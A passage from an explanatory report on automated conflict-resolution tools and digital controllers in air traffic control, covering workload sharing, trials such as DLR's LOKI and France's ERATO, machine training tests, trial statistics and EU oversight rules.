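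In simulations with real traffic data, the software consistently gave the more complex flights to the human and kept the two workloads balanced. But in a trial, two professional controllers had little trust in either the software's allocation or the automation itself, and they manually reassigned many flights. Two people are too few to show how controllers in general would react, but the trial does show a problem that the simulations could not. Every flight a controller reassigns takes up some of the time the automation should save.

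### Conflicts between her aircraft and the machine's

Conflicts are most awkward when the controller manages one aircraft and the machine manages the other. If the controller turns her aircraft left to pass behind the machine's, and the machine slows its aircraft to let hers pass in front, the two changes may cancel out. Such interference contributed to some of the losses of separation in NASA's 2010 simulations.

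Dividing flights at random would produce many mixed conflicts, in which the controller has one aircraft and the machine has the other. If the machine controls ten of twenty aircraft, 100 of the 190 pairs, or 53%, are mixed. If it controls five, 75 pairs are mixed, and if it controls two, 36 are. An even split creates the most mixed pairs. Giving the machine flights that hardly meet any others reduces the number of mixed pairs that turn into conflicts, which is a good reason to allocate by interactions. Verkade's software also accounts for the expected number of mixed interactions.

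De Rooij concludes that the machine should be able to give the same instructions as controllers and account for the same agreements with neighbouring sectors. If a written agreement requires aircraft B to leave the sector at 35,000 feet but the machine doesn't account for it, the machine may keep B at 37,000 feet and leave the controller to bring it down through her own traffic.

When a mixed conflict arises, the simplest rule is to put both aircraft under one decision-maker. Diedrich showed experts prototype displays in a workshop and an online questionnaire, covering a conflict, a partial system failure and a pilot's request for a new level. He concludes from their answers that in a conflict the machine should return both aircraft to the controller together, with a countdown to the transfer. He found no advantage in controller and machine sharing control of one aircraft, for instance by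 letting the controller decide only its level. These findings rest on opinions about prototypes, and nobody measured whether controllers who received two aircraft together solved the conflict in time.

### DLR's digital controller

DLR has also built a machine that controls whole flights, in a project called LOKI with the German and Austrian air traffic control providers, EASA, IFATCA and others. Bruder (2024), its scientific lead, gives the project's dates as April 2022 to March 2026. One motive was the shortage of controllers. According to Engel, Jung and Wozny (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"*, delays caused by air traffic control constraints cost airlines in Europe around €1.9 billion a year.

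DLR wants one controller and a machine to do the work of the two controllers who usually staff a sector. Before it built the digital controller, it tested a single human controller with additional support tools. *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (Hunger and Materne, 2025) reports a simulation in which twelve controllers worked alone and in a team of two. They worked in each setup at two traffic levels, both above 80% of the sector's maximum capacity.

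The controllers took significantly longer to respond to the workload rating prompts when working alone, although their ratings did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. Hunger and Materne conclude that single-controller operation has substantial potential. The slower responses are a reason for caution, because they suggest the controllers had less attention to spare even if they did not feel much busier.

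*Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, by Böhm, Meier and colleagues, explains why DLR went further. In earlier simulations, a single controller handled up to 80% of the sector's declared capacity, the amount of traffic it officially accepts, but the many new tools created extra work. The digital controller therefore gives clearances directly to the aircraft it can handle, while the human controls the others, oversees the machine's flights and keeps the final say. In the third stage of ARGOS, by contrast, nobody supervises the basic traffic.

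Böhm and colleagues tested two designs for how controllers and the machine communicate, one based on flight strips (the traditional summaries of each flight) and one with a separate display. Four controllers and six other experts looked at a still picture of the traffic. After a signal, they dealt with a conflict, an emergency or a direct route on the machine's display, then looked back at the picture and tried to spot what had changed.

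| | Flight strips | Separate display |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Average time to deal with the event | 19.6 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
| Found the change, conflict | 100% | 88% |
| Found the change, emergency | 44% | 63% |
| Found the change, direct route | 56% | 38% |

Participants preferred the separate display but missed more than a third of the changes with it. Real controllers might notice more because they would see aircraft move, or less because they would also have other work. Most participants found the change in the conflict, but many missed it in the other two cases, so a controller can be well aware of conflicts without knowing what else the machine has done.

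These times also give a rough idea of the controller's workload after a sudden failure. If the machine returned eight aircraft at once and each needed 19 seconds of attention, she would need about two and a half minutes for all of them. She would look at the most urgent first, but only if she knew which ones they were.

One version of the concept gave the machine all traffic above 36,500 feet. The controllers liked the clear boundary but found it complicated in emergencies. An aircraft with a pressurisation problem, for example, has to descend quickly out of the machine's airspace, just when the controller needs to act. The controllers also preferred to handle complex situations themselves.

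In June 2026, DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* reported that human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than a sector's specified maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* describes this as up to 125% of declared capacity and reports that European controllers handled it "safely and efficiently". Neither account gives the number of controllers, the length of the runs, the number of flights the machine took or how often aircraft lost separation. They also don't describe a comparison with a normal team of two at the same traffic level.

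That comparison matters because providers set declared capacity with a margin for bad weather, unusual requests and tired staff, so two good controllers in a simulator might manage 125% for an hour without a digital colleague. If they can, the result shows that the machine can replace the second controller, which would still be valuable, but not that it raises the sector's limit. "Up to" could also refer to the best run rather than a typical one.

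If a single controller can handle 80% of declared capacity, as in the earlier simulations, the machine must take at least 36% of the flights when traffic reaches 125% of declared capacity. It would have to take more to make up for the time the controller spends overseeing it. The claim is plausible, but without details of the trial's design it is weak evidence for raising the traffic limit of a real sector.

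### Should a controller approve every action?

The strongest reason to require the controller's approval is that she has information the software lacks, such as a clearance she forgot to enter or an unusual exit level she agreed by telephone. Under management by consent, she can use this information before an aircraft starts to turn. If the machine acts alone, she can only correct it afterwards, when there is less time and the pilot is already following a clearance.

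Verkade, drawing on de Rooij's work, replies that approving each proposal is like supervising a trainee. The controller has to work out what each proposal is meant to do and whether it will succeed, which can take as long as solving the conflict herself.

The comparison with instructors and trainees also supports approval in some ways. Instructors catch trainees' mistakes, partly because they can ask trainees what they are planning. They also expect to stop supervising once the trainee qualifies. Defenders of approval could treat it as a similar probation period for the machine, and the second stage of ARGOS might serve that purpose. The provider would then need better evidence that the machine is ready than a high acceptance rate.

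The number of advisories also affects whether controllers approve them without a proper check. If a proper check takes 25 seconds and a controller can spend a third of her time on checks, she can approve 24 advisories in half an hour. That is more than enough for Homola's runs at current traffic, but far fewer than the 105 advisories that participants requested at triple traffic. At that rate, requiring a controller to approve every advisory would not ensure that she had considered each one. The provider would have to limit traffic, reduce the number of advisories or let the machine handle some flights alone.

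De Rooij's work suggests that controllers can prepare for machine failures by solving the difficult conflicts themselves, which gives them more practice than clicking on solutions to every conflict. Supporters of approval argue that it also prepares controllers, by keeping them familiar with all the traffic. However, approval doesn't guarantee familiarity, because a controller can accept a turn without forming any picture of the aircraft around it.

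But handing basic flights to the machine removes easy work that may be useful. Routine climbs and descents help a controller follow the traffic, and quiet minutes between difficult conflicts give her time to plan. If managers fill the free time with more complex flights, her job will be harder than it is today, and she will have less capacity to take the basic flights back. Hendrickx's promise of "less stress but more traffic" depends on how much traffic managers add.

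The case for having the controller approve each resolution is strongest at today's traffic levels, when advisories are few and she already knows the aircraft involved. Letting the machine manage some flights entirely makes more sense where those flights rarely conflict with hers and the traffic stays safe long enough for her to take over. Management by exception, in which the machine acts unless she vetoes its decision, is hardest to defend as a human check when the time to veto is short, because it makes her responsible for decisions she may have had only 15 seconds to consider.

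## How are these systems tested before controllers rely on them?

Before a provider lets a machine propose resolutions in real traffic, let alone carry them out, it needs evidence that the machine and its controllers can cope. European projects collect this evidence using a shared method, which Borkenhagen, Makins and Valmorisco (2006) called a "standard" for all European air traffic research in *The "European" Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM)*. The method grades how mature an idea is. At V2, developers have shown that the idea is feasible, and at V3, that it is nearly ready for industry to build. The "V3" in the titles of the SESAR reports on the Prague and Bulgarian exercises refers to this grade.

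### From simulated to real traffic

A new tool typically goes through five kinds of test, though developers may repeat some and skip others.

| Stage | Traffic | Who separates the aircraft | What developers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-time simulation | Simulated | Software | How often the tool finds a solution, and what defeats it |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation | Simulated | Controllers with the tool | How controllers check and use the advisories |
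| Shadow mode | Real | Controllers without the tool | How the tool copes with real data, weather and local habits |
| Live trial | Real | Controllers with the tool, for limited periods | Whether the tool fits in with the rest of the work |
| Monitored operation | Real | Controllers with the tool, every day | Rare failures and slow changes in habits |

In fast-time simulation, software simulates the aircraft, pilots and controllers, so a computer can work through a day of traffic much faster than real time. Developers can repeat the same day with stronger winds, slower pilots or twice as many flights. Fast-time simulation is the only stage that can quickly produce millions of advisories, but its results depend on which errors the developers include. The NASA simulations in which Erzberger's method resolved every conflict included no wind effects or pilot delay. A subtler mistake is to use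 the same trajectory predictor in the tool and in the simulator that tests it. The simulated aircraft then fly exactly as the tool predicts, so the test leaves out prediction errors, the largest source of faulty advisories.

Human-in-the-loop simulation adds real controllers, and it provides most of the evidence on trust, workload and acceptance. It can also include real crews or cockpit equipment. EUROCONTROL (2022) linked one such simulation to an Airbus A330 cockpit simulator at another site, and the two exchanged clearances and the aircraft's own predicted path. With a cockpit connected, a team can measure how long a crew takes to respond instead of assuming 15 or 30 seconds. EUROCONTROL also collected controllers' opinions of their new tasks and displays, and compared measurements with a baseline scenario. The baseline matters because controllers may like a tool that makes no difference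 to the traffic.

In shadow mode, the tool receives live flight data but cannot affect the aircraft. EUROCONTROL, the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and the Swedish provider LFV tested medium-term conflict detection this way at the Malmö centre. According to the aviation journalist Kelly, they set up extra tactical and planning positions to shadow one of the centre's sectors. These trials can expose problems nobody thought to simulate, such as a neighbouring centre sending flight data late.

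Developers have trouble telling whether the tool was right, because the controllers on duty keep changing the traffic. If the tool predicts that aircraft A and B will pass 2.8 miles apart and the controller turns B a minute later, nobody can tell whether the distance would have been 2.8 miles or 6. Developers can directly check only the predictions on which nobody acted, and those are mostly the ones that the controllers considered harmless. The developers have to simulate the rest, as well as the tool's solutions, which no pilot ever flies. A controller at the shadow position also knows that a wrong answer has no consequences.

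Live trials remove that difficulty but pose some risk to traffic. Providers usually limit them to a few positions and quiet periods, and keep the old system ready. EUROCONTROL tried its detection tool live at Maastricht, Malmö and Rome. FlightGlobal reported that after two years of field testing, EUROCONTROL considered the trials proof that warnings up to 20 minutes ahead help controllers plan. However, EUROCONTROL had developed the tool itself, and its conclusion was about warnings, which leave the solution to the controller. A live trial of advisories would need stricter precautions because a mistake by the tool could go straight into a clearance.

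### ERATO in French control rooms

ERATO, designed by the French provider DSNA, is an example of a tool that has been through the later stages. It picks out the aircraft that a controller should consider together and hides the others. It also tests clearances and warns when an aircraft leaves its cleared path. A separate function in the same package shows the minimum distance between two aircraft and when they will reach it, in one of three colours. The colours mean that the controller need not act, should watch the pair, or should act. The tool doesn't indicate which aircraft to turn, so its output is not quite an advisory.

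DSNA's *ERATO* (2022) reports that live trials in France and real-time simulations in Italy showed significant benefits for safety and capacity. DSNA expected about 700 controllers at Brest, Bordeaux and Brindisi to be using ERATO by the end of 2015. Brest completed the switch on 18 December that year, adopting ERATO as part of a larger system that also replaced paper flight strips with electronic displays.

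Significant technical failures soon followed, delaying the planned capacity increase and disrupting traffic well beyond Brest. Airlines complained that they had received too little warning and could not find out when capacity would recover. A successful trial at a few positions could not have ruled out these failures, because it doesn't put a whole centre's traffic through the new system for weeks with no other system to fall back on.

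Bordeaux changed over almost a year later, on 17 November 2016. ATC Network's *Modernization of En-route Air Traffic Control System at the Bordeaux ACC* explains that DSNA reduced capacity for two weeks so that the centre's 280 controllers could master the system in live traffic. EUROCONTROL had predicted from traffic simulations that up to 500 flights a day would need to avoid the area, and the military limited its high-altitude training. DSNA had involved EUROCONTROL, neighbouring centres and airlines much earlier than at Brest, and capacity recovered quickly. In its transition plan for the European network, EUROCONTROL treats a new control system, like a centre's move to a new building, as an event that may temporarily reduce capacity.

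A provider that plans for a drop in capacity accepts that simulator training doesn't fully prepare controllers. Controllers who are still learning where the buttons are have less attention for the traffic, and with an advisory tool they would also be learning which advice to doubt.

DSNA then monitored the system in use. Brest handled 14% more traffic in the first nine months of 2017 than in the same months of 2015, yet DSNA reports fewer losses of separation and says the new system contributed significantly to the reduction. If conflicts increase with the square of traffic, as Homola assumed, controllers had about 30% more conflicts to resolve.

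Flow managers could also let more aircraft through when they had to limit a sector. In the ten sectors and combinations of sectors that DSNA lists, the average limit rose by 2% to 27%. The total duration of limits fell by more than 60% in the most affected sectors. Flow-management delay was 10% lower than in 2015, after a peak in 2016 that included the changeover.

These figures come from two years of real traffic, which no simulation can offer, but they are weaker evidence for the effect of ERATO than for that of the whole reorganisation. Paper strips disappeared at the same time, and DSNA partly credits staffing and better flow management for the shorter delays. The comparison year may also have been unusually poor, since controllers have to leave the control room to train for a new system. To separate these causes, DSNA would have needed to compare the results with those of a similar centre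 that kept its old equipment, or to compare several centres that changed at different times.

DSNA's follow-up also compared what controllers had learned in training with how they worked afterwards. It covered how they coped with storms and unusual routes and handled growing traffic in real time. For advisories, this comparison would be the best chance of catching complacency. If the course taught controllers to look for a third aircraft before accepting a turn, observers could return after a year to see whether they still did.

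### The controllers' college as a test for machines

An agent that makes its own decisions, like those of Project Bluebird, needs a different kind of initial test. Counting losses of separation in a simulator is not enough, because an agent can avoid them all and still control traffic in a way that no instructor would allow. Carvell and colleagues therefore adapted the five-month basic course for new British trainees into Machine Basic Training. They worked out the details over a year, in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors.

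Human trainees on the course control about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, with a person at another desk playing the pilots. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Controlling means getting aircraft where they need to go with well-judged headings and levels. Coordination means making and keeping agreements with neighbouring sectors.

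The machine version leaves out communication and human factors. Agents send instructions directly to the simulator without speaking to anyone. It also simplifies coordination, because the exercises fix the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and the agent only has to meet them. Developers can switch off the wind if their agent cannot handle it.

Agents can repeat the practice exercises as often as their developers like but, like trainees, they don't see the test exercises in advance. In the test, an agent controls traffic in three exercises of 30 minutes each, while an instructor watches and writes a report on each one. The instructor grades each area of performance as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and decides whether each area is satisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass, and no fixed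 number of points guarantees a pass. Small isolated errors rarely lead to failure, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

#### Do instructors agree on the grades?

A test that relies on judgement is useful only if different judges reach similar conclusions. Carvell and colleagues collected 19 scenarios of about half an hour each, some recorded from trainees and others from agents. At least seven instructors scored each scenario independently.

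Spearman's rho, which compares how two instructors rank the same runs, averaged 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Kendall's W, which measures agreement in the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both values were clearly lower when the researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, so the agreement was not a coincidence. Instructors were also about as consistent in scoring machines as in scoring trainees, even though they might have had trouble applying human standards to unfamiliar techniques.

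The two statistics are nearly the same result, so one does not separately confirm the other. For m instructors without tied ranks, the mean rho equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is 0.58 for seven instructors and a W of 0.64.

At 0.59, the agreement seems moderate, though Carvell and colleagues call it strong. The four-grade scale may lower the figure, since there is little to compare when instructors give nearly everyone the same grade. A panel's average would be much more reliable than one instructor's score. By the standard formula for combining raters, the averages of two panels of seven should correlate at about 0.91. No panel grades an agent's test, so the grade for a single run depends partly on who was watching. The three runs and the assessor's review reduce this problem.

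The team also checked whether aircraft in its simulator behaved like those in the college's. It fed in the clearances from 46 exercises that trainees had flown between November 2024 and June 2025. The average error was about a quarter of a mile or less sideways and under 40 feet vertically. At least 92% of the aircraft in each exercise stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of their original paths, and the team examined the others by hand. This is good evidence that the agents faced the same conflicts as trainees. But it compares one simulator with another, so it doesn't show how either agent would perform in real climb rates and winds.

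#### Hawk and Falcon

The team tested two unfinished agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from controller interviews, training materials and instructors' comments. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising levels sooner. Falcon, which has no such rules, represents each flight's plan as a series of points and levels, then repeatedly adjusts all the plans, keeping changes that make them safer or more efficient.

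| Agent and test | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit levels. It did less well than Hawk in controlling because it tended to use finely optimised paths rather than the orderly techniques that instructors teach. Controllers would probably also find such paths harder to check.

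The first report on Hawk shows why written comments are more useful to developers than a score. In three cases, an aircraft left the sector at the wrong level, and one missed its level by so much that it affected two sectors above. The assessor noted that Hawk had not tried making that aircraft circle to lose height. Hawk's plans also seemed short-term. The developers changed its rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level.

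Some of that progress may be specific to the test. Carvell and colleagues used three exercises, and by August the developers had read detailed reports on how Hawk had failed those exercises. The change to Hawk's planning suggests that the developers may have corrected general faults, but only exercises they had not seen could show how much of the improvement carries over. Falcon did not take part in the second round.

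Neither Falcon nor Hawk had a loss of separation in its exercises, so a test that counted only such losses would have passed both agents. Safety was still the problem, however. Falcon's assessor found several situations in which the agent had not ensured separation. Hawk's assessor counted six such failures and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk later corrected with headings.

The instructor's standard is stricter, and it has to be, because the three runs total only an hour and a half. If losses of separation happened at random at a steady rate, an agent that caused an average of two an hour would still have about a 5% chance of completing all three runs without one. Failures to ensure separation are much more common than actual losses, so an assessor can learn something from them in three short runs.

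#### What the test leaves out

Machine Basic Training tests the agent alone, so no controller decides whether to accept Hawk's clearances. That is reasonable for a machine that may one day control whole flights, and the test would also screen out a poor source of advisories. But if Hawk's six failures to ensure separation had come from advisories, a controller would have had to catch one about every 15 minutes. The test doesn't show whether the controller would have caught them or how much work that would have taken.

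A controller and an agent working together could do better or worse than the agent's grade suggests. The controller might easily spot Hawk's mistakes if they always had the same cause. If a later version passed in every area, she might stop looking for mistakes. An agent's pass also wouldn't show whether she could take back its traffic when it failed, or whether its plans would interfere with hers.

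Passing would be only a first step even for the agent, because the basic course comes at the beginning of a British controller's training. Carvell and colleagues plan to add more procedures. Because the college's exercises are confidential, they also intend to release an open sector with equivalent ones. Outside researchers could then repeat the tests, but developers could also practise on the public exercises.

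### Three thousand advisories without a mistake

Suppose a provider runs a tool in shadow mode, experts examine 3,000 of its advisories, and none is unsafe. It is tempting to conclude that the tool is almost perfect. But if each advisory has a probability p of being unsafe, and the advisories are independent, the probability of seeing no unsafe ones among n is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the probability of n clean advisories to 5% gives the largest failure rate p consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is roughly 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 clean advisories, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

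The trial's results are therefore consistent with either tool in the complacency example, even though one was ten times safer than the other.

| True rate of unsafe advisories | Chance that 3,000 are all safe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

The provider would need 30,000 advisories with none unsafe, or 150 shifts' worth at 200 a shift, to show with the same confidence that no more than 1 in 10,000 is unsafe. For 1 in a million, it would need 3 million. If one of the 3,000 advisories is unsafe, the upper limit on the unsafe rate rises to about 0.16%.

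The calculation is also more favorable to the tool than a real trial would be, because it assumes that the advisories are independent. A tool that recalculates every 30 seconds might give ten versions of the same advice for one conflict, which would be closer to one test than to ten. If all 3,000 advisories came from a calm week in May, they would provide little evidence of how the tool performs during thunderstorms in July. Experts can also overlook an unsafe advisory, particularly in shadow mode, where no aircraft follows it.

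Developers can't simply add up test results from year to year if they keep changing the tool. An update that affects how the software predicts or ranks manoeuvres may introduce new faults, so advisories from the old version count as evidence about the new one only to the extent that the parts that produced them are unchanged. This is a larger problem for software that learns, because retraining can change its answers across all situations at once.

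A provider therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence. Fast-time simulation can supply the millions of cases, while shadow mode can show whether the simulated errors resemble real ones. If a tool uses fixed rules, engineers can also prove some of its properties by analysing those rules. The provider can rely on other protections, such as the controller's check and the short-term alert, only if it has tested them too.

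### Few controllers, short runs and planted faults

Tests of how well controllers check advisories have the same statistical limit, with much smaller samples. Suppose twelve controllers each see one faulty advisory and all reject it. At 95% confidence, controllers in general could still accept up to 22% of such advisories. Many of the simulations in earlier sections had between four and sixteen participants, and even MAHALO, with 34 controllers, was small for this purpose.

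Comparing two displays takes more controllers than most projects can find. If controllers catch 80% of faulty advisories with one display and 50% with the other, and each controller uses only one display, researchers need nearly 40 controllers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A centre can rarely spare 80 controllers, which is one reason researchers turn to students and retired controllers. Students are available in large numbers but lack the skills needed to check advisories well.

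Only the first fault a controller sees in a test shows how she behaves when she has learned to trust the tool. After that, she knows it can be wrong and checks more carefully. The sample size therefore depends largely on how many controllers take part rather than how many faults each one sees.

The first fault should also come after a long run of good advice. At a realistic rate of 1 in 1,000, twelve controllers would need about 60 shifts of simulation to see one fault each on average. Researchers instead make faults far more common, so their results probably understate complacency.

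Controllers in a simulator trial know they are being tested. A controller who is being observed may check an advisory more carefully than she would on a normal shift. She may also take a risk she would never take with real passengers, or accept bad advice to see what happens. Researchers can reduce the extra checking by leaving controllers alone with the tool for longer, but mistakes in a simulator still have no real consequences.

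Controllers behave most naturally in live traffic, where the consequences are real, but researchers cannot responsibly plant a faulty advisory there and have to wait for faults to occur. The best they can do is measure behaviour both in the simulator and in service. If controllers look at nearby aircraft before accepting a turn in the simulator but mostly stop doing so in service, the simulator results overstate how often they catch faults.

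### What a good trial reports

Earlier trials suggest more useful measures than headline results such as "controllers accepted 90% of advisories" or "workload fell", which leave out most of what a provider needs to know.

| Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Share of sound and of faulty advisories accepted, given separately | A persuasive tool raises both |
| Share of conflicts resolved when the tool gives no advice | A controller can check every advisory well and still miss these |
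| Losses of separation, and cases where separation was not ensured | The second kind is common enough to count in a short trial |
| Time from the advisory to the start of the manoeuvre | A correct solution can fail if it starts late |
| Workload over time, including peaks | An average can hide the most dangerous minutes |
| Time to regain control after the tool stops | Extra traffic may leave too little of it |
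| The same measures without the tool | Good results may come from good controllers |

Each faulty advisory should contain an error that real software could make and that the controller could find with the information she has, such as a turn towards an aircraft that has just started to climb. If the display doesn't show the climb, her accepting the advisory is stronger evidence of a flaw in the display than of a failure to check. Some faults should be obvious and others subtle. The team should give the fault early to some controllers and late to others, because a lower catch rate in the late group would be direct evidence of complacency.

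Machine Basic Training could be used to test how well controllers perform with an agent's advisories. Controllers could work the same exercises with and without the advisories, and the agent could also work them alone. Instructors could then score recordings of all three conditions without knowing which was which. If controllers ensured separation no better with the advisories than without them, the advisories would need another benefit, perhaps shorter routes, to be worth using.

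A report also has to say how many controllers took part, how experienced they were, how long they practised, how many separate conflicts they saw, and in what weather and traffic, because readers need these details to interpret the other figures. DLR's accounts of its 125% result omit several of them. Averages should come with the range between controllers, since a tool that helps ten controllers and confuses two may still look good on average.

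Finally, the team should decide before the trial which results would stop or delay the tool's introduction. MAHALO's most useful pattern came from a comparison that the researchers chose after seeing the data. Such comparisons are useful for finding ideas, but they are a poor basis for approving a system. A provider that has already paid for a tool and announced its opening date will find it easier to explain away two accepted faults out of twelve if it hasn't set a limit of one beforehand.

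## What do regulators require of the human role, and who answers for a bad advisory?

Even with good trial results, a provider must satisfy aviation law before using a tool on real traffic. European Union law contains very little about how a controller should check a machine's proposal. Most of the detail is in guidance and proposals from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), which were not binding as of October 2026.

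### Binding rules for ground equipment

Under Regulation 2017/373, before an EU provider changes its functional system (the equipment, procedures and people that together deliver the service), it must assess whether the change is safe. A provider that introduces advisories therefore has to consider the controllers as well as the software. However, as EASA notes in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the assessment covers people "from a safety perspective, not necessarily from a human factors perspective." The regulation deals with controllers' fatigue, stress, rosters and use of drugs or alcohol, but it doesn't require anyone to apply human factors when designing equipment.

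Cockpit designers face stricter rules than designers of air traffic management systems. To certify a large aeroplane, they must make crew errors less likely and help crews manage the errors that still occur. EASA found no equivalent requirement for air traffic management, so it refers applicants to assessment methods from SESAR and EUROCONTROL.

A display might replace one advisory with another just as the controller clicks, so that she accepts a turn she hasn't read. A provider that notices this hazard in its safety assessment has to address it. But the rules don't require the designer to look for such a fault, so a provider without human factors specialists may miss it.

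Regulations 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 cover the approval of ground equipment and of the organisations that design or make it. An advisory tool would probably need a certificate from EASA, because the rules require one for equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft. The manufacturer would then have to satisfy both EASA and the provider that buys the tool. In the terms of reference for its work on AI rules, EASA lists both regulations and the rules on controllers' licences among those concerned.

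### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements would suit a controller's advisory tool well, but Article 14 does not apply to it directly because EU lawmakers left aviation safety to aviation law. Instead, under Article 108, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components.

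The EU widened this duty in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an unofficial guide, reproduces the paragraph that lawmakers added to seven articles of the EU's basic aviation law. Two of those articles, 50 and 53, concern controllers and the organisations that train them. The European Parliament research briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the aviation changes as minor and meant to make the high-risk requirements apply consistently in civil aviation.

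The duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to apply them. The same package is much stricter about machinery, for which the Commission must adopt rules that reflect the high-risk requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. The new aviation paragraphs set no date. A controller whose display has no reject button, like the Italian display in MAHALO, could not rely on Article 14 to demand one and would need an aviation rule that gives her the same right.

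EASA has started to write such rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the Act's high-risk requirements. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation was to last three months and that NPA 2025-07 was the first of two proposals. The second, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

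### What a tool should explain

Until those rules exist, EASA's concept paper is the most detailed European account of what a tool should give its user. EASA says the paper is not definitive guidance, although the agency can use its contents in individual approval projects. The paper lists conflict detection and resolution as an example of level 2A, where the machine works towards the human's goal. Its guidance on explanation starts one level lower, at 1B, where the machine only assists with decisions.

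| | AI Act's high-risk requirements | EASA's concept paper |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The user can interpret the output | The user can judge whether the proposal is appropriate |
| Override | The user can disregard, reverse or stop the system | The system can handle a rejected proposal |
| Training | Instructions describe the system's limits and how to oversee it | Users learn what to do when the system reports low confidence or unfamiliar conditions |
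| Monitoring | The system keeps automatic logs | The system checks its own inputs and outputs, and its operation can be reconstructed afterwards |

EASA suggests that an explanation might include the aim of the proposal, the contextual facts the software used, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. For an advisory, this could include the age of the wind forecast and the presence of a third aircraft that rules out a climb. EASA wants explanations to be short when time is critical, with more detail available on request, and wants developers to ensure that the explanations are valid. It also regards training as a form of explanation in advance, because a controller who knows how a tool works can often infer the reason for a proposal.

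Some of this guidance fits poorly with the evidence on complacency. EASA says that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while those with little trust may ask for more before accepting its decision. But controllers who no longer doubt the tool have the greatest need to see that its data is old. EASA also lets users adjust the level of detail where the system offers this. A controller who reduces the explanations after six months without a problem could lose the facts she would need to notice the next error. It would be safer to let her shorten the general reasoning but keep the few facts on which the solution depends.

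The paper covers only machine learning. The AWARE tool, which follows fixed rules, would fall outside it, although controllers need to understand its advice just as much. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of the next edition, with comments open until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, meaning software that reasons from rules and stored knowledge. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* counts search and optimisation methods as symbolic AI, so much of the conflict resolution software described earlier might eventually come under the guidance. The draft also explores advanced automation, where the human may be remote from the operation or absent.

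### Override, training and recording

In *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability*, the international controllers' federation IFATCA (2025) summarises EASA's aims for teamwork between people and machines. When procedures require a person to confirm the machine's decision, the system should be able to request a cross-check. It should also be able to process a rejection and act on it. For example, if a controller rejects a turn for one aircraft, an advisory tool could search for a solution that moves the other aircraft instead of showing the same turn again 30 seconds later.

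A further aim is for the system to detect poor decisions by the user in time-critical situations, then alert and assist her. This could catch a dangerous clearance, but the controller may know something that is missing from the software's data. In the Delft experiment, the software treated participants' deliberate temporary conflicts as mistakes. If it did the same with a working controller, she would get an unnecessary warning at a busy moment.

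EASA wants the system to estimate the confidence of its output and to detect when conditions differ from those it was designed for. Training should then teach users how to respond. A useful procedure would name specific actions. For example, when the tool reports that storms have taken the traffic outside its design conditions, controllers might go back to finding conflicts themselves and the supervisor might limit the traffic. A general instruction to "exercise caution" would leave each controller to decide what that means while aircraft are converging.

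The paper also calls for records. The provider needs records to check whether controllers use the tool safely, and the developer needs them to notice if real traffic drifts from what the software was designed for. Accident investigators need them to reconstruct what the software received and displayed and how the controller responded, which may require voice recordings or even images of the controller's actions at the workstation.

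Such records would be much better evidence than a button log. But the official investigations EASA has in mind are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Controllers may accept detailed recording for that purpose and still fear that an employer or prosecutor will use the same records.

In its 2026 paper, EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and how the applicant handles alerts, explanations, override and training. These questions would show the weakness of a plan that relies on a controller approving an advisory every 17 seconds, as participants did at triple traffic in Homola's study.

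Under a principle in the same paper, an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. EASA doesn't apply this principle specifically to conflict resolution advisories, and a controller's approval shouldn't count as that kind of verification, because controllers have little time, often use the same flight data as the software, and have already seen its answer. Before accepting weaker evidence about a tool on the grounds that controllers check it, a provider would have to measure how many faults they catch.

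### The United States and Britain

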